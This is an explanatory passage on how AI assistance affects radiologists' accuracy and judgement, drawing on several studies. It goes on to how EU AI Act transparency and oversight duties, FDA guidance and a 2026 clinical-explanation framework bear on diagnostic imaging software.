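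In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of AI varied widely among 140 of these radiologists. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. Although AI helped juniors most in the eye-tracking study, a hospital therefore cannot safely assume that it will help its own juniors most. The AI's errors were a better predictor of its effect, since inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate.

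Patel's later analysis of the same collection of experiments, *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, found that 227 radiologists were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up when they had AI than when they had only the history. More follow-up could mean that they caught more disease or sent more healthy people for scans, so a trial of a new display should count both.

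Hospitals also differ in how much time they give radiologists to resolve a disagreement with AI. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists at a large US hospital who used AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. In all three departments, the AI often contradicted the radiologist's first impression without giving a reason, which left the radiologist less certain.

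Only the lung radiologists consistently took the AI's results into account. They went back to the image, looked for what the AI might have responded to and tried to reconcile the result with their own reading. The other two departments did not do this, and the AI had little influence on their judgements. All three departments were in one hospital, and their tasks differed as well as their habits. A radiologist can go back to a marked lung nodule and examine it, but an estimated bone age gives them much less to check.

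### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act generally treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, which covers most diagnostic imaging software. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to provide instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that allows the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override its output or stop the system.

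These duties were originally set to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Neither article requires an explanation in clinical terms. A developer could try to comply by providing a score, a heat map and a clear manual, as long as radiologists could interpret them.

In the United States, the FDA has published advice on transparency but no binding rule about the form of an explanation. In guiding principles issued in 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators advised manufacturers to tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how the developer tested it. A hospital could learn from such a card how often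 a nodule detector is wrong, but not why it marked a particular patient's lung.

Savage, Sulam and colleagues come closest to calling for clinical language in a framework published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2026. They argue that an explanation must first be technically sound, then suit both the user and the clinical task. A box suits a search for a lesion, a measurement suits a decision that depends on a threshold, and similar cases suit an overall judgement such as bone age. Staging a lung cancer may require marking the tumours, giving their sizes and describing features such as spread into the lung's lining.

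One argument for putting technical soundness first draws on an experiment with a sham AI model that detected almost no aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Radiologists did no worse with its heat maps than with those of a good model. Rewriting such a model's output in a radiologist's vocabulary would not make it more useful.

The framework allows text that resembles an ordinary report, but it does not require it and has no legal force. A hospital that wants named findings, comparisons with the prior scan and a Lung-RADS category will have to ask for them when it buys the system.
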